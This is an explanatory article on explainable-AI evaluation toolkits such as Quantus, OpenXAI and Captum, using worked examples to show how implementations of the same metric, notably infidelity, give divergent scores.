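# Explainability Evaluation Toolkits and Divergent Implementations of the Same Metric

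## Explanation metrics and why toolkits were built to compute them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to make a trained model's predictions understandable to people. Its most common product is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance to one prediction. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the attribution is a heatmap over the pixels. If a model rejects a loan application, the attribution is a list of numbers, one for income, another for age and so on.

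Many methods produce such attributions, and they often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers score them with metrics. A metric computes a quality score from an explanation, a model and an input. An explainability evaluation toolkit is a code library of metrics that users run on their own models and explanations. Quantus and OpenXAI are two of the better known. Most metrics first appear as a formula in a paper, and the formula leaves some choices to the programmer, so two toolkits can return very different scores for metrics with the same name.

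### Two attributions for one prediction

The model f = 2a + b outputs 7 at the point a = 3, b = 1. One possible attribution is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes with each input. Here it is (2, 1), so increasing a raises the output by twice as much. Another is the drop in output when each input is set to zero in turn. Here it is (6, 1), and these two numbers add up to the output of 7.

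Both are valid. The gradient, (2, 1), is a sensitivity-type attribution. It gives how fast the output changes with each feature, which is what someone needs if they want to change the output. The pair (6, 1) is a contribution-type attribution. It gives the amount that each feature's present value added to the output, which is what someone needs if they want to know where the 7 came from.

In the small model both attributions put a first, but the order can flip. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. For an investor who holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000,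 and the first investment comes out on top. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, which must be a slip, since its own total of 115,000 needs 10,000.)

Contributions are measured from a starting point, here called the reference input. In the small model, the contributions measured from (0, 0) are (6, 1). Measured from (3, 0), they are (0, 1), where a contributes 0 because it has the same value in the input and the reference. If the average input in the data is (2, 2), the contributions measured from it are (2, −1). These add up to 1, the amount by which this output exceeds the average output of 6.

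*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) examines how much this matters in trained networks. Koenen and Wright simulated tabular data in which they knew the effect of every feature, trained 200 networks on it, and checked whether a feature's attribution rose and fell with its true effect across the test cases. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlation with the true effect scattered around zero. This is expected for a linear effect, because the gradient is the same at every input and so cannot track an effect that varies from case to case. In a second simulation, only half of twenty features influenced the outcome, and they tested whether the ten largest attributions picked out those features. The gradient was close to perfect at this for linear effects and for categorical variables. The networks were small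 and the data were simple, without correlated features or interactions, but the same method did badly on one reasonable test and very well on another. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the infidelity metric, had already recommended comparing the two types of attribution separately.

### The methods that recur

Gradient saliency takes the absolute value of each partial derivative. This discards the sign, so f = 2a + b and f = 2a − b both get (2, 1). For colour images, some programs then sum over the colour channels and others take the maximum, so implementations of even this oldest and simplest method differ.

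Saliency has another weakness, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for an output that it produced alone. The paper's remedy is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

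IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose the function rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat after that, and the input is x = 2. Starting from zero, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, matching the change in the function's value. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a neural network, so a program approximates it with a finite number of steps, which someone has to choose.

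SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the features as the players and the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction as the payoff. Each feature gets its average contribution over the combinations of other features it could join. For the small model with average input (2, 2), that gives the (2, −1) found above. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs approximate the values. GradientShap, one such approximation for neural networks, computes Integrated Gradients from many reference inputs drawn from the data and averages the results.

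LIME instead fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input and uses the simple model's weights as the attribution.

On a linear model, most contribution-type methods give the same attributions if they use the same reference input. Ancona and colleagues prove this for the methods they study, including Integrated Gradients. They also prove that when a model does not behave linearly, none of these methods can correctly predict the output change for every possible set of removed features. For example, if f = ab and both inputs are 1, removing a, b or both lowers the output by 1. Because the features interact, no attribution with one number per feature can predict all three changes. The attribution (1, 1) correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, but it predicts a drop of 2 when both are removed. Integrated Gradients from zero gives (½, ½), which correctly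 predicts the effect of removing both but only half the effect of removing either one.

### Scoring an explanation when nobody knows the correct one

Researchers can score a classifier by comparing its predictions with labels, but explanations rarely come with labels. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of this literature, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain that producing a correct explanation to compare against would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what people want the explanation to reveal. The multiplication example suggests that even this knowledge isn't always enough to identify a single correct explanation, since the model there is fully known and two attributions are still defensible.

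For a long time, researchers usually judged explanations by looking at them instead of measuring their quality. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. It found that one in three evaluated the method only with hand-picked examples, and one in five tested it with users. Looking at a strange heatmap doesn't reveal whether the method failed or the network recognises dogs by the grass behind them. A convincing heatmap is also ambiguous, because it may not depend on the network. The review cites work in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no access to the network.

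So researchers turned to proxies, quantities that a computer can calculate and that ought to come out well if the explanation is good. If the attribution ranks some pixels highest, for instance, then blanking out those pixels should change the output a lot. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, the paper that presents the toolkit, sort the proxies into six families:

- Faithfulness metrics measure how well the explanation matches what the model actually relies on, typically by checking that more important features affect the output more.
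- Robustness metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the output stays about the same.
- Localisation metrics measure how much of the attribution falls inside a region of interest, such as a box that a person drew around the dog.
- Complexity metrics measure how few features the explanation needs.
- Randomisation metrics measure how far the explanation deteriorates when someone scrambles the model's parameters or the data labels.
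- Axiomatic metrics measure whether the explanation has certain mathematical properties, such as adding up to the right total.

A useless explanation can still score well on one family of metrics. For example, a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly robust. *EXACT* (2024), which proposes a benchmarking platform, makes a more general criticism. It classes the metrics in existing toolkits as "secondary" criteria, which test properties of an explanation other than its direct correctness, and cites work in which robustness and faithfulness metrics gave better scores to explanations that attributed importance to suppressor features. A suppressor carries no information about the target but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Whether it should receive an attribution depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model, which does use it,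 or the data. Most faithfulness metrics are designed to assess explanations of the model.

A family can contain many metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues traced more than 400 metrics to 362 publications and condensed them into 41 groups. Many of the original metrics differed only in settings, evaluation set-up or details of the dataset. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, had the most groups of any property, and they found no generally accepted way to quantify it.

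### Why the toolkits appeared

Before the toolkits, researchers who proposed a new explanation method usually wrote their own evaluation code. Hedström and colleagues report that researchers kept inventing new tests, ran them with different parameters, and preprocessed and normalised the attributions in different ways, "each leading to different or even contrasting results". A reader could not tell whether method A had beaten method B because its explanations were better or because of different normalisation. The natural response was a shared, tested library that anyone could inspect. Quantus focuses on the metrics, and *OpenXAI* (2022) adds public dashboards for comparing explanation methods.

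Other groups built toolkits at about the same time. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, by Le, Nauta and colleagues, found 17 toolkits with 86 metrics between them as of December 2022. Several toolkits implemented the same popular metrics, and four had their own version of infidelity. These libraries were an improvement on ad hoc code for each paper because each was consistent with itself, but implementations could now differ between libraries instead of between papers.

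### Metric, setting and implementation

Two scores for the same explanation can differ because they come from different metrics, from one metric with different settings, or from two programs that implement one metric differently. The small model can show all three cases. A toy metric is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in output when only that feature is removed. Lower scores are better. Infidelity works on the same principle with more elaborate perturbations.

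A program "removes" a feature by replacing its value with another, and the replacement value is a setting. If the replacement is zero, removing a lowers the output by 6 and removing b lowers it by 1. If the replacement is the average value of 2, removing a lowers the output by 2 and removing b raises it by 1. A programmer might also rescale every attribution so that its largest entry is 1, a common step for heatmaps, where only the pattern matters.

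| Replacement value | Attributions rescaled? | Score of the contributions (6, 1) | Score of the gradient (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | no | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | yes | 12.85 | 12.63 |

In the first row, the contributions score much better than the gradient, and in the second the gradient scores better. In the third, both score poorly, with the gradient slightly ahead, because rescaling has destroyed the match between the attributions and the size of the output changes. A metric that only checks the order of the features would give both attributions a perfect score when the replacement value is zero, since both rank feature a first and removing it does change the output more.

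The toy metric's formula covers all three rows. If two researchers know that one of them used zero and the other used the average, they can discuss which is more sensible. If they each ran a toolkit with its default settings, they may never learn that the defaults differed, and they are left with two numbers under one metric name. Rescaling is worse when it is built into the code and the user can't switch it off, because the two programs will disagree even after someone matches every visible setting. For comparing toolkits, an implementation is the metric with all of these choices filled in, whether or not the user can see them.

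The effect also occurs outside toy examples. Le and colleagues computed infidelity for one explanation of one image with the original code and three toolkits, all at their default settings, and got scores from about 1 to more than 24,000. The same metric can also have different names. Le and colleagues report that Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus is the same metric as Sensitivity in Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework.

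Evaluation software for language models has a similar problem. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal configuration, and scores on the same benchmark differed by as much as 22 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, one package compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, another joined each answer to the question before ranking them, and the third compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. *SafetyRepro* concludes that disclosing a configuration is not enough to reproduce the score in a different package.

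## What the toolkits fix and what they leave to the user

Scoring an explanation method requires choosing the data, the model, the settings for the method and the metric, and a way to combine thousands of scores into one result. Toolkits differ in how many of these choices their developers have already made. In Quantus the user makes nearly all of them, while OpenXAI comes with a preset choice for each.

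### Quantus

Quantus users start with a trained model, a batch of inputs, a label for each input, and attributions they have already computed by any method. They then pick a metric, set its options and run it. Hedström and colleagues use pixel flipping as their example. This metric replaces pixels one after another, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's output along the way. If the ranking is good, the output should drop early. The options in the example set the replacement value to black and make the program rank attributions by absolute value.

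The absolute-value option can reverse the result. Suppose the model is f = 5 + 2a − 3b and both inputs are 1, so the output is 4 and the contributions measured from zero are 2 and −3. If the program keeps the signs, a ranks first, and replacing it with zero lowers the output to 2, as expected for a good explanation. If the program takes absolute values, b ranks first, and replacing it with zero raises the output to 7, even though the explanation is exactly right for this model in both runs.

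Besides changing the listed options, users can supply their own function for a step such as choosing the replacement value. Hedström and colleagues built the library this way because they think no single metric suits every task. They use it to show how the choice of replacement value affects the ranking of explanation methods on ImageNet photographs.

### The warnings and disclaimers in Quantus

Hedström and colleagues write that a metric's settings can greatly affect its result, and that practitioners know this well but have not acknowledged it publicly, so they added warnings, checks and written guidelines to Quantus. As of January 2026, the library's *User guidelines* list three choices that usually change results significantly: how the metric perturbs the input, whether and how the program normalises the attributions, and whether it keeps their signs. The guidelines also advise users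 to score a random control, because a metric that cannot tell a real explanation from random numbers is no use in that setting.

The guidelines contain a disclaimer about the code itself. The researchers who proposed the metrics have not verified the versions in Quantus, and the developers expect differences for three reasons:

- The original researchers usually did not publish their source code.
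- Some papers give no mathematical definition of the metric.
- Some papers do not describe how their authors chose the settings.

Without the original code, a programmer can still implement the formula but has nothing to test the result against. Without a formula, the programmer has to work out a definition from the prose. If the settings are missing, the toolkit's developers choose the defaults, which users may mistake for the original settings. Closing these gaps doesn't guarantee agreement. Infidelity has a published formula and public code, but the four implementations that Le and colleagues compared still gave very different scores.

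Quantus' developers also warn that a metric may not measure the quality it is named after. Their example is complexity, which is scored by entropy, a measure of how evenly an attribution is spread over the features. An explanation that puts everything on one pixel has very low entropy, but people may not find it easy to understand. The developers also point out that researchers designed most metrics for image classification, so it isn't always clear how to configure them for other data.

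The guidelines also describe a case in which two features are highly correlated and a model uses only one of them. After retraining, the new model might use the other. A faithful explanation will then change completely, and a user who expected the same explanation for both models could wrongly conclude that the explanation method is unstable.

All of this is sound advice, but users who follow the guidelines and read the original publication before using a metric may not find the settings there, as the disclaimers warn.

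### OpenXAI

An OpenXAI evaluation has four steps, and the package supplies something for each:

1. The user loads a dataset by name, for example German Credit, which describes 1,000 credit applicants. There are seven real tabular datasets and one synthetic one.
2. The user loads a trained model for that dataset. There are two per dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which makes sixteen in all.
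3. The user picks one of six explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. A random control is also available.
4. The user picks a metric and runs it.

The paper gives the number of metrics as eleven in its abstract, eight for faithfulness and three for stability, but as twenty-two in some later passages. The larger number probably includes each metric a second time as a fairness check, in which OpenXAI compares the average scores for a majority and a minority group.

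One of the eleven is Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI). It adds a little random noise to the k features that the explanation ranks highest, leaves the others alone, and measures how far the predicted probability moves on average:

PGI(x, k) = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ]

Here x′ is a noisy copy of the input x, and E is the average over many copies. A higher score is better. A companion metric, PGU, adds the noise to the remaining features instead, so a lower score is better.

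The formula doesn't specify how much noise to add, how many copies to make or which k to use. *OpenXAI* adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to features scaled from 0 to 1, and makes 100 copies. A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount, so the program flips it with a probability of 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 8 per cent. This equals the average size of the noise, so both kinds of feature change equally on average. The program computes the score for every possible k, takes the area under the resulting curve, and averages over up to 1,000 test cases. Each test case's position in the dataset is its random seed, so a second run uses the same noise.

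These choices affect which explanations do well. PGI nudges features slightly and never removes them, so it gives higher scores to explanations that rank features by how fast the output responds. In the example from Ancona and colleagues, the total return from two investments is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If both receive noise of the same size, a change to the second moves the output almost ten times as far. PGI therefore scores the sensitivity ranking higher, even for the investor whose total came mostly from the first investment. In the paper's own results, plain gradients are among the best methods on PGI.

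The settings of the explanation methods also matter. OpenXAI runs Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the difference between the actual input and the reference input. For the model f = 2a + b at a = 3 and b = 1, with a zero reference, the usual version gives (6, 1), while OpenXAI's version gives (2, 1), which is the gradient. The appendix lists this setting, but someone who sees only "Integrated Gradients" in a results table would probably expect the scores to measure each input's contribution to the output.

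Even in a package this complete, the default settings can differ from those used in the published benchmark. The appendix gives the default noise in the perturbation code as 0.05, with a 3 per cent chance of flipping a yes/no feature. The paper's faithfulness experiments used 0.1 and about 8 per cent. A user who kept the defaults would add half as much noise to continuous features as the published experiments did.

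Users who rely on a supplied model also accept its weaknesses. The neural network for German Credit classifies 61.5 per cent of test cases correctly, and the one for Adult Income 84.6 per cent. The Quantus guidelines warn that explanations of a poorly performing model will be useless, so a method's score on German Credit may be a poor guide to how it would perform on a better model.

OpenXAI users can add their own datasets, models, explanation methods and metrics, and they can ask the developers to include a new method in the package. The leaderboards compare explanation methods on OpenXAI's datasets, so users have no published scores to compare with their results on a private dataset.

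### Captum and the other explanation libraries

Evaluation is a small part of Captum. The user supplies the data and the model, computes an attribution with one of the library's methods, and can then score it with two metrics, infidelity and maximum sensitivity. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2020) describes both. Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the attribution when the input is perturbed slightly. Captum has a default method for sampling these perturbations, which users can replace with their own.

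Infidelity is the average squared gap between the output change that an explanation predicts for a perturbation and the change that occurs:

INFD = E[ (Iᵀ Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Φ is the attribution and I is the perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature. The predicted change IᵀΦ is each feature's attribution times the amount subtracted from it, summed over all features.

This works for sensitivity-type attributions but not for contribution-type ones. In the small model, setting a to zero subtracts 3 from it, so I = (3, 0), and the output falls by 6. The gradient (2, 1) correctly predicts a fall of 3 × 2 = 6. The contributions (6, 1) would predict 3 × 6 = 18, a squared error of 144, even though 6 is a's correct contribution.

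The mistake comes from multiplying by the distance twice, since the contribution already includes it. For contribution-type attributions, Kokhlikyan and colleagues therefore replace I with a list of ones and zeros that marks which features went back to their reference values. With (1, 0), the contributions predict 6, and the error is zero.

The metric has two calculations under one name, and the right one depends on whether the attributions are sensitivities or contributions. The numbers (6, 1) could be either, so the user has to know which they are. The calculation for contributions also works only if the perturbation resets features to the reference values that the explanation method used. A contribution measured from zero does not predict the change when a metric replaces the feature with random noise.

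AIX360 and InterpretDL are also explanation libraries with some evaluation code. AIX360 implements two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity. InterpretDL, which works with the PaddlePaddle framework, implements infidelity, several metrics that delete or insert pixels, and the pointing game, a localisation metric.

XAI-Bench is closer to OpenXAI. It generates synthetic data with known explanations and compares six methods on five metrics from the command line. *OpenXAI* cites the criticism that a model trained on the synthetic data may make its predictions in a different way, so the known explanation can be wrong for that model.

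### BEExAI and XAI-Units

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) presents a library for tabular data, with a pipeline that prepares the data, trains models, computes attributions, scores them and builds a benchmark. The library has eight explanation methods and nine metrics, six of them for faithfulness. Users can run the pipeline on their own table, and the developers have published results on 53 datasets for a neural network and for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees.

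Many settings in this benchmark are debatable, and the paper gives reasons for them. For example, when a metric removes a feature, the benchmark replaces its value with zero, because zero inputs tend to push a neural network's output towards zero. But the benchmark also rescales each column by its quantiles. If the rescaled values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, zero stands for the lowest value in the column, so "removing" a person's age would mean giving them the youngest age in the dataset. Sithakoul and colleagues offer other replacement values and say the effect of this choice needs more research.

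They also treat regression differently from classification. For regression, where the model predicts a quantity, they take absolute values of the attributions. They argue that positive and negative contributions both help the model reach its prediction, so the largest ones matter most whatever their sign. They add that keeping the signs gave less satisfactory results on two faithfulness metrics. The argument is reasonable, but the results are weak support for the choice, because if developers adjust a metric until its scores look as expected, those scores can't show that the expectation was right.

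To summarise results across datasets, BEExAI counts how often each method comes first on each metric. This makes different metrics easy to read side by side, but it ignores how far ahead the first method is. On a dataset of diamond prices, saliency has the best infidelity for the neural network at 0.098, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.100. Both scores vary by about 0.003 across five random seeds, so the order could easily have been different, but the count still gives saliency a full win. Because scores can be close, the paper also reports how often each method finishes in the top two.

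Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) go further in *XAI-Units* and fix the model's reasoning by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know how each network reaches its output. They pair these networks with synthetic datasets, and each pair tests one kind of behaviour. In one, a feature can cancel the effect of another, as when a doctor disregards a normal temperature because the patient has just taken a drug to reduce fever. Where the correct attribution is known, each dataset's default metric is usually the average squared distance from it. Where it isn't, the default is one of Captum's two metrics.

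These tests revealed a problem in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT, a contribution-type method that compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input. Lee and colleagues tested it on a classifier in which some features add the same amount to the score of every class. Such features cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so their attributions should be zero. Captum's default gave an average error of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over five trials.

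The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the raw class scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities, and then normalising the result. Captum's code normalised only when the user explained the probabilities. Explaining the raw scores reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the normalisation brought it to zero.

Even a flawless metric would have given DeepLIFT a very poor score here, and a user could easily have blamed the method itself. The problem may also affect OpenXAI, BEExAI and XAI-Units, which all take most of their explanation methods from Captum. BEExAI applies Captum's DeepLIFT to classification networks that end in a softmax step, so its classification results for DeepLIFT may contain the same deviation.

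### More comparable, but narrower

The table shows who makes each choice. For OpenXAI, BEExAI and XAI-Units, it describes the published benchmark, but users who run the code themselves can change many of these choices.

| Toolkit | Data | Model | Explanation method | Metric settings | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | User | User | User | Options the user can change | User |
| Captum | User | User | User picks from the library | Default for maximum sensitivity; user can change it | User |
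| OpenXAI | 8 datasets | 16 trained models | 6 methods and a random control | Published values | Area under the curve over k, then the average over test cases |
| BEExAI | 53 datasets | Neural network and XGBoost, trained by a set recipe | 6 of the 8 methods | Zero as replacement value; absolute values for regression | Average over 5 seeds, then share of first places |
| XAI-Units | Synthetic, one set per behaviour | Set by hand, with trained versions for comparison | Mostly Captum's methods | Default metric per dataset | Average over 5 trials |

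If two research groups run OpenXAI's PGI with the published settings on the same trained network, they score the same test cases with the same noise. A difference between their explanation methods' scores then can't come from the data, the model or the metric. But the result only covers small models and tables with at most 60 columns, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a large image classifier.

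A Quantus user has the opposite problem. A hospital can score explanations of the scan classifier it uses, which is the result it needs. But it cannot compare that score with one from another hospital's paper, because the models and images differ even if the metric settings match.

Fixing every choice also doesn't make scores comparable across packages. OpenXAI perturbs features with small noise, while BEExAI sets them to zero. The resulting scores share the name faithfulness, but they could rank the same methods on the same network differently.

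### Which qualities the metrics cover

On 1 December 2022, Le and colleagues searched GitHub for toolkits to survey and found 48 repositories. They added results from a general web search and from the programme of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and dropped every project that had no metric for explanations. Of the 17 that remained, 12 were built mainly for evaluation and 5 were explanation libraries with some evaluation code, such as Captum. Two people then classified each of the 86 metrics by the quality it measures, using twelve criteria from an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues.

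Seven of the twelve criteria had at least one metric. Most of the metrics measured correctness (whether the explanation matches the model), continuity (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) or coherence (whether the explanation fits what people know or what other methods find). Completeness, consistency, contrastivity and compactness had only a few. Nobody had implemented a metric for the other five:

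- how complex the interactions between features in the explanation are;
- how the explanation is presented;
- whether it includes information about probability or certainty;
- whether it meets the user's needs;
- how far the user can interact with it.

Le and colleagues think some of these are better suited to user studies. But a method can rank first on every leaderboard without anyone having checked whether its explanations help the people who read them.

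Coverage was also uneven. Quantus covered six criteria, more than any other toolkit, and eight toolkits covered only one. There were 52 metrics for heatmaps and 51 for feature importance, with many counted in both groups, but only two for decision trees and rules.

Some metrics also appear in several toolkits, such as Faithfulness Estimate in Quantus, AIX360 and XAI-Bench. But metrics with the same name can differ. Quantus, Shapash and XAI-Eval all have a metric called Consistency, and the survey puts each in a different category. Shapash's version measures whether explanation methods agree with each other, XAI-Eval's belongs with tests of whether equivalent models get the same explanation, and Quantus' belongs with tests of how explanations and predictions vary together.

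One program can also measure two different qualities, depending on its inputs. OpenXAI's Feature Agreement computes the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. The score measures correctness if one of them is a ground-truth explanation, but only agreement if both come from ordinary methods, since both could be wrong. The survey lists the metric under both headings.

### Versions, upkeep and citations

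A toolkit changes over time, so its name alone does not identify the code behind a score. Hedström and colleagues listed 27 metrics for Quantus in their comparison of libraries. Sithakoul and colleagues counted 37 in 2024, but noted that some overlap or are versions of the same metric, so the total depends on how one counts.

Le and colleagues advise researchers to report the toolkit's version and settings along with the metric's name, and call comparisons between publications without this information "meaningless". In 2022 that advice was hard to follow for most evaluation toolkits. Of the 12 in the survey, only Quantus and a toolkit called Ablation had numbered releases. For the rest, including OpenXAI, a researcher would have had to cite a specific commit.

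Leaderboards need upkeep as well, because someone has to add each new method before it can be compared. *OpenXAI* promised regular updates and covered eight datasets. When Sithakoul and colleagues described the toolkit in 2024, they mentioned leaderboards for six datasets.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, propose a new explanation method and cite Quantus as the comprehensive toolkit for evaluation. They use Faithfulness Correlation for tabular data and Sparseness for both tables and images. Their image heatmaps are too coarse for a test that changes single pixels, so they measure faithfulness there by deleting whole regions under a procedure of their own. This is a sensible adaptation, and they acknowledge that no metric is neutral between families of explanation methods. However, readers cannot compare those image scores with pixel-level faithfulness scores from other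 papers.

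## Infidelity computed by four implementations

The four implementations of infidelity differ widely, even though the metric has a published formula and public code. Le and colleagues chose it for their cross-toolkit test because it had more implementations than any other metric in their survey.

### The formula and its open part

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the metric as

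INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[ (Iᵀ Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ], with I drawn from μ

This is the formula given earlier for Captum, with μ added for the distribution of the perturbations. E is the average over μ. As before, Φ is the attribution, I is the amount subtracted from each feature of the input x, and IᵀΦ is the output change that the explanation predicts. The model f has a single output here, such as the score of the predicted class.

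A score of 0 means the explanation predicts every change correctly. The score has no upper limit and is in squared units of the model's output, so a score of 100 means a typical error of about 10.

The example is again f = 2a + b at a = 3, b = 1, and each perturbation lowers either a or b by 1, with equal probability. The output falls by 2 if a changes and by 1 if b does. The gradient (2, 1) predicts both changes correctly, so its infidelity is 0. The contributions (6, 1) predict falls of 6 and 1, so they are wrong by 4 for a and right for b. Their squared errors, 16 and 0, average to an infidelity of 8.

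The formula leaves μ open. Yeh and colleagues suggest several options, such as moving the whole input to a reference input, moving only a random subset of the features there, or adding noise to the reference. They see this freedom as an advantage, and they prove that each kind of perturbation makes a different explanation optimal:

- If the only perturbation moves the whole input to a reference input, any attribution whose contributions add up to the difference in output is optimal. Integrated Gradients is one.
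- If each perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient is optimal.
- If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the optimal attribution is the drop in output when that feature goes.
- If the perturbations set random subsets of features to zero, with a particular weighting of subset sizes, the Shapley values are optimal.

The multiplication model from earlier, f = ab with both inputs at 1, shows how the best attribution depends on the perturbations. If the perturbations set one feature at a time to zero, the attribution (1, 1) scores 0 and (½, ½) scores 0.25. If they set both to zero at once, (½, ½) scores 0 and (1, 1) scores 1. If the distribution contains all three removals (a, b, or both) with equal weight, the best attribution is (⅔, ⅔), which scores 0.11, because minimizing infidelity means fitting the output changes to the perturbations by least squares.

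So when two toolkits use different perturbations, their scores can differ by more than scale or noise. Each toolkit can give its best score to a different explanation, and each result can be correct for that toolkit's perturbations.

Infidelity can work well when the perturbation is chosen to suit the question. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. They computed infidelity with perturbations that covered one half of the picture, and asked 16 people to tell from the explanations which half each classifier used. The explanation built to minimise infidelity scored 0.00, and people who saw it were right 88 per cent of the time. Integrated Gradients scored 0.35 (53 per cent right), a smoothed gradient 0.38 (50 per cent) and the plain gradient 0.55 (47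 per cent).

The ranking by infidelity matched the ranking by people's accuracy. But the study was small, and the top-ranked explanation had an advantage because it was built using the same comparison between halves that people had to make.

### One digit scored four times

Le and colleagues took one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a classifier from the original infidelity paper. They used Quantus to compute three attributions: Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and Saliency. They computed the infidelity of each with the original code, Quantus, Captum and InterpretDL, all at default settings. They left out another toolkit, XAI-Bench, because it did not specify its input format and would have needed a lot of adaptation.

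| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

Lower infidelity is better, so all four implementations rank Integrated Gradients first, GradientShap second and Saliency last. However, the gaps between the scores differ. Saliency is only slightly worse than GradientShap in Captum, but about 200 times worse in Quantus. Someone who saw only the Captum row might consider Saliency a reasonable, faster substitute, but the Quantus row doesn't support that conclusion.

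Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different default perturbations. They advise against comparing scores across toolkits but think comparisons within one toolkit are still valuable.

The shared order is encouraging, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from one image, and two of the three methods, Integrated Gradients and GradientShap, are closely related. The order may also not hold elsewhere. In the results that Yeh and colleagues averaged over 50 images, Integrated Gradients beat gradient times input on MNIST, with an infidelity of 1.88 against 2.38. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the two were nearly tied, with Integrated Gradients slightly worse at 16.03 against 15.99.

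Each program also uses its own perturbations, number of samples and treatment of the attribution, so the table can't show which of these choices mattered.

### What the programs do by default

Le and colleagues tested Quantus 0.3.1, Captum 0.5.0 and InterpretDL 2.4.1. The table below describes the current releases, in which some settings may have changed. It also includes attribench, another benchmarking library with its own version of infidelity.

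| Implementation | Perturbation | Number of perturbations | Model output | Rescales the attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Noise or square patches | 1,000 in the paper's experiments | Raw class scores | Yes |
| Quantus | Black square patches, 4 pixels wide | 10 | Raw class scores, with probabilities as an option | No |
| Captum | User must supply it | 10 | Whatever the user's function returns | Off, with an option to turn it on |
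| InterpretDL | Grey square patches, 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide | Every position on a grid | Raw class scores | Always |
| attribench | User must supply it | User must choose | User chooses one or more | Always |

Captum has no default perturbation, so the results in its row can't come entirely from default settings. Le and colleagues must have supplied a function, but they don't describe it. The obvious candidate is the example in Captum's documentation, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every pixel. BEExAI uses the same standard deviation by default.

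The scores make that candidate unlikely. A network responds almost linearly to noise this small, so infidelity is roughly 0.003² times the squared distance between the attribution and the gradient. For a 784-pixel MNIST image to score 5,735, the attribution would have to differ from the gradient by about 900 at a typical pixel. A gradient of 900 is hard to believe for a digit classifier, because brightening a single pixel from black to white would then move the class score by hundreds. Either the function was different, or the image or the attributions were on an unusual scale.

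InterpretDL's developers wrote its default perturbation for colour photographs. The program enlarges each image to 224 pixels a side, which a network built for 28-pixel digits normally can't accept. Without the enlargement, even the smallest patch doesn't fit and the program generates no perturbations, so this run must also have involved some adaptation.

The grey patches also suit digit images badly. Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, so it predicts no change in the output when a patch turns part of the background grey, but the network may well react to a grey square next to the digit. The black patches in Quantus leave those background pixels unchanged.

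The choice between raw class scores and probabilities matters when the model is confident. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9999. If a patch lowers that class's raw score by 3 and leaves the other scores alone, the probability falls only to about 0.998. An attribution that correctly predicts the fall of 3 has no error if the program measures raw scores, but a squared error of about 9 if it measures probabilities. attribench lets the user request several outputs in one run and reports a separate score for each combination of output and perturbation, so users can at least see the effect of this choice.

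### Captum's flag for the type of attribution

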